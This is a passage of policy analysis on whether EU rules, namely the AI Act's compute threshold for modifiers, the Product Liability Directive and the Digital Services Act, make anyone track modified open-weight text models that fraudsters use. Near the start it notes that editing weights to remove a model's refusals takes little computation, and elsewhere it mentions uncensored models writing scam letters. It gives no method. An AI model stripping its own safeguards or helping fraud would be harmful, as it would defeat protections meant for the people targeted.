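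Hardly any modified model on a hub comes close to this threshold. If the original model took 10²⁴ calculations to train, a modifier would have to perform more than 3.3 × 10²³. A home computer doing 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need over a century. Removing a model's refusals by editing its weights takes a tiny fraction of that computation. The guideline is based on how much computation a change took, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous the change is.

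Even a company that crossed the threshold would often have only paperwork to complete, and only for its modification. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license, with its weights public, are exempt from some of the documentation but still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them and reduce the risks they find. This might lead a large developer to study how people modify its models, but it does not require the developer to track every modified version.

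Two other EU rules take effect in December 2026:

| Rule | What it changes | Does it reach a fraudster's text model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban under the AI Act, from 2 December | Prohibits AI practices that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | No, it concerns sexual content |
| Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after 9 December | Makes companies liable for harm caused by defective software, including AI, even if they weren't negligent | Probably not |

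The Product Liability Directive would do little for victims of fraud committed with a modified model. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable for it as if it were the manufacturer, but the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that would cover a typical hobbyist's upload. The directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as savings lost to a fraudster. A victim would also struggle to show that the model was defective, since it wrote exactly the letter the fraudster wanted.

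The directive could still lead companies to spend more on testing. A company that builds a free model into a product it sells can be liable for defects in that model, which gives it a reason to test the model before using it, even where the people at risk are its customers.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hubs to handle reports of illegal content, as Hawkins and colleagues note. But someone else must first find and report the content, and an uncensored text model is usually legal.

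None of these rules makes anyone pay to track modified text models, and neither does the pressure from payment companies or the duty to deal with child sexual abuse material. It would be hard for a government to apply Varian's idea by charging hubs for fraud committed with the models they host. Attack traffic can be traced to the network it came from, but a letter from a fake bank carries no reliable sign of which model wrote it, let alone where the fraudster downloaded the model. Requiring hubs to test certain models at upload would be easier, because that duty wouldn't depend on tracing a victim's loss to a particular file.
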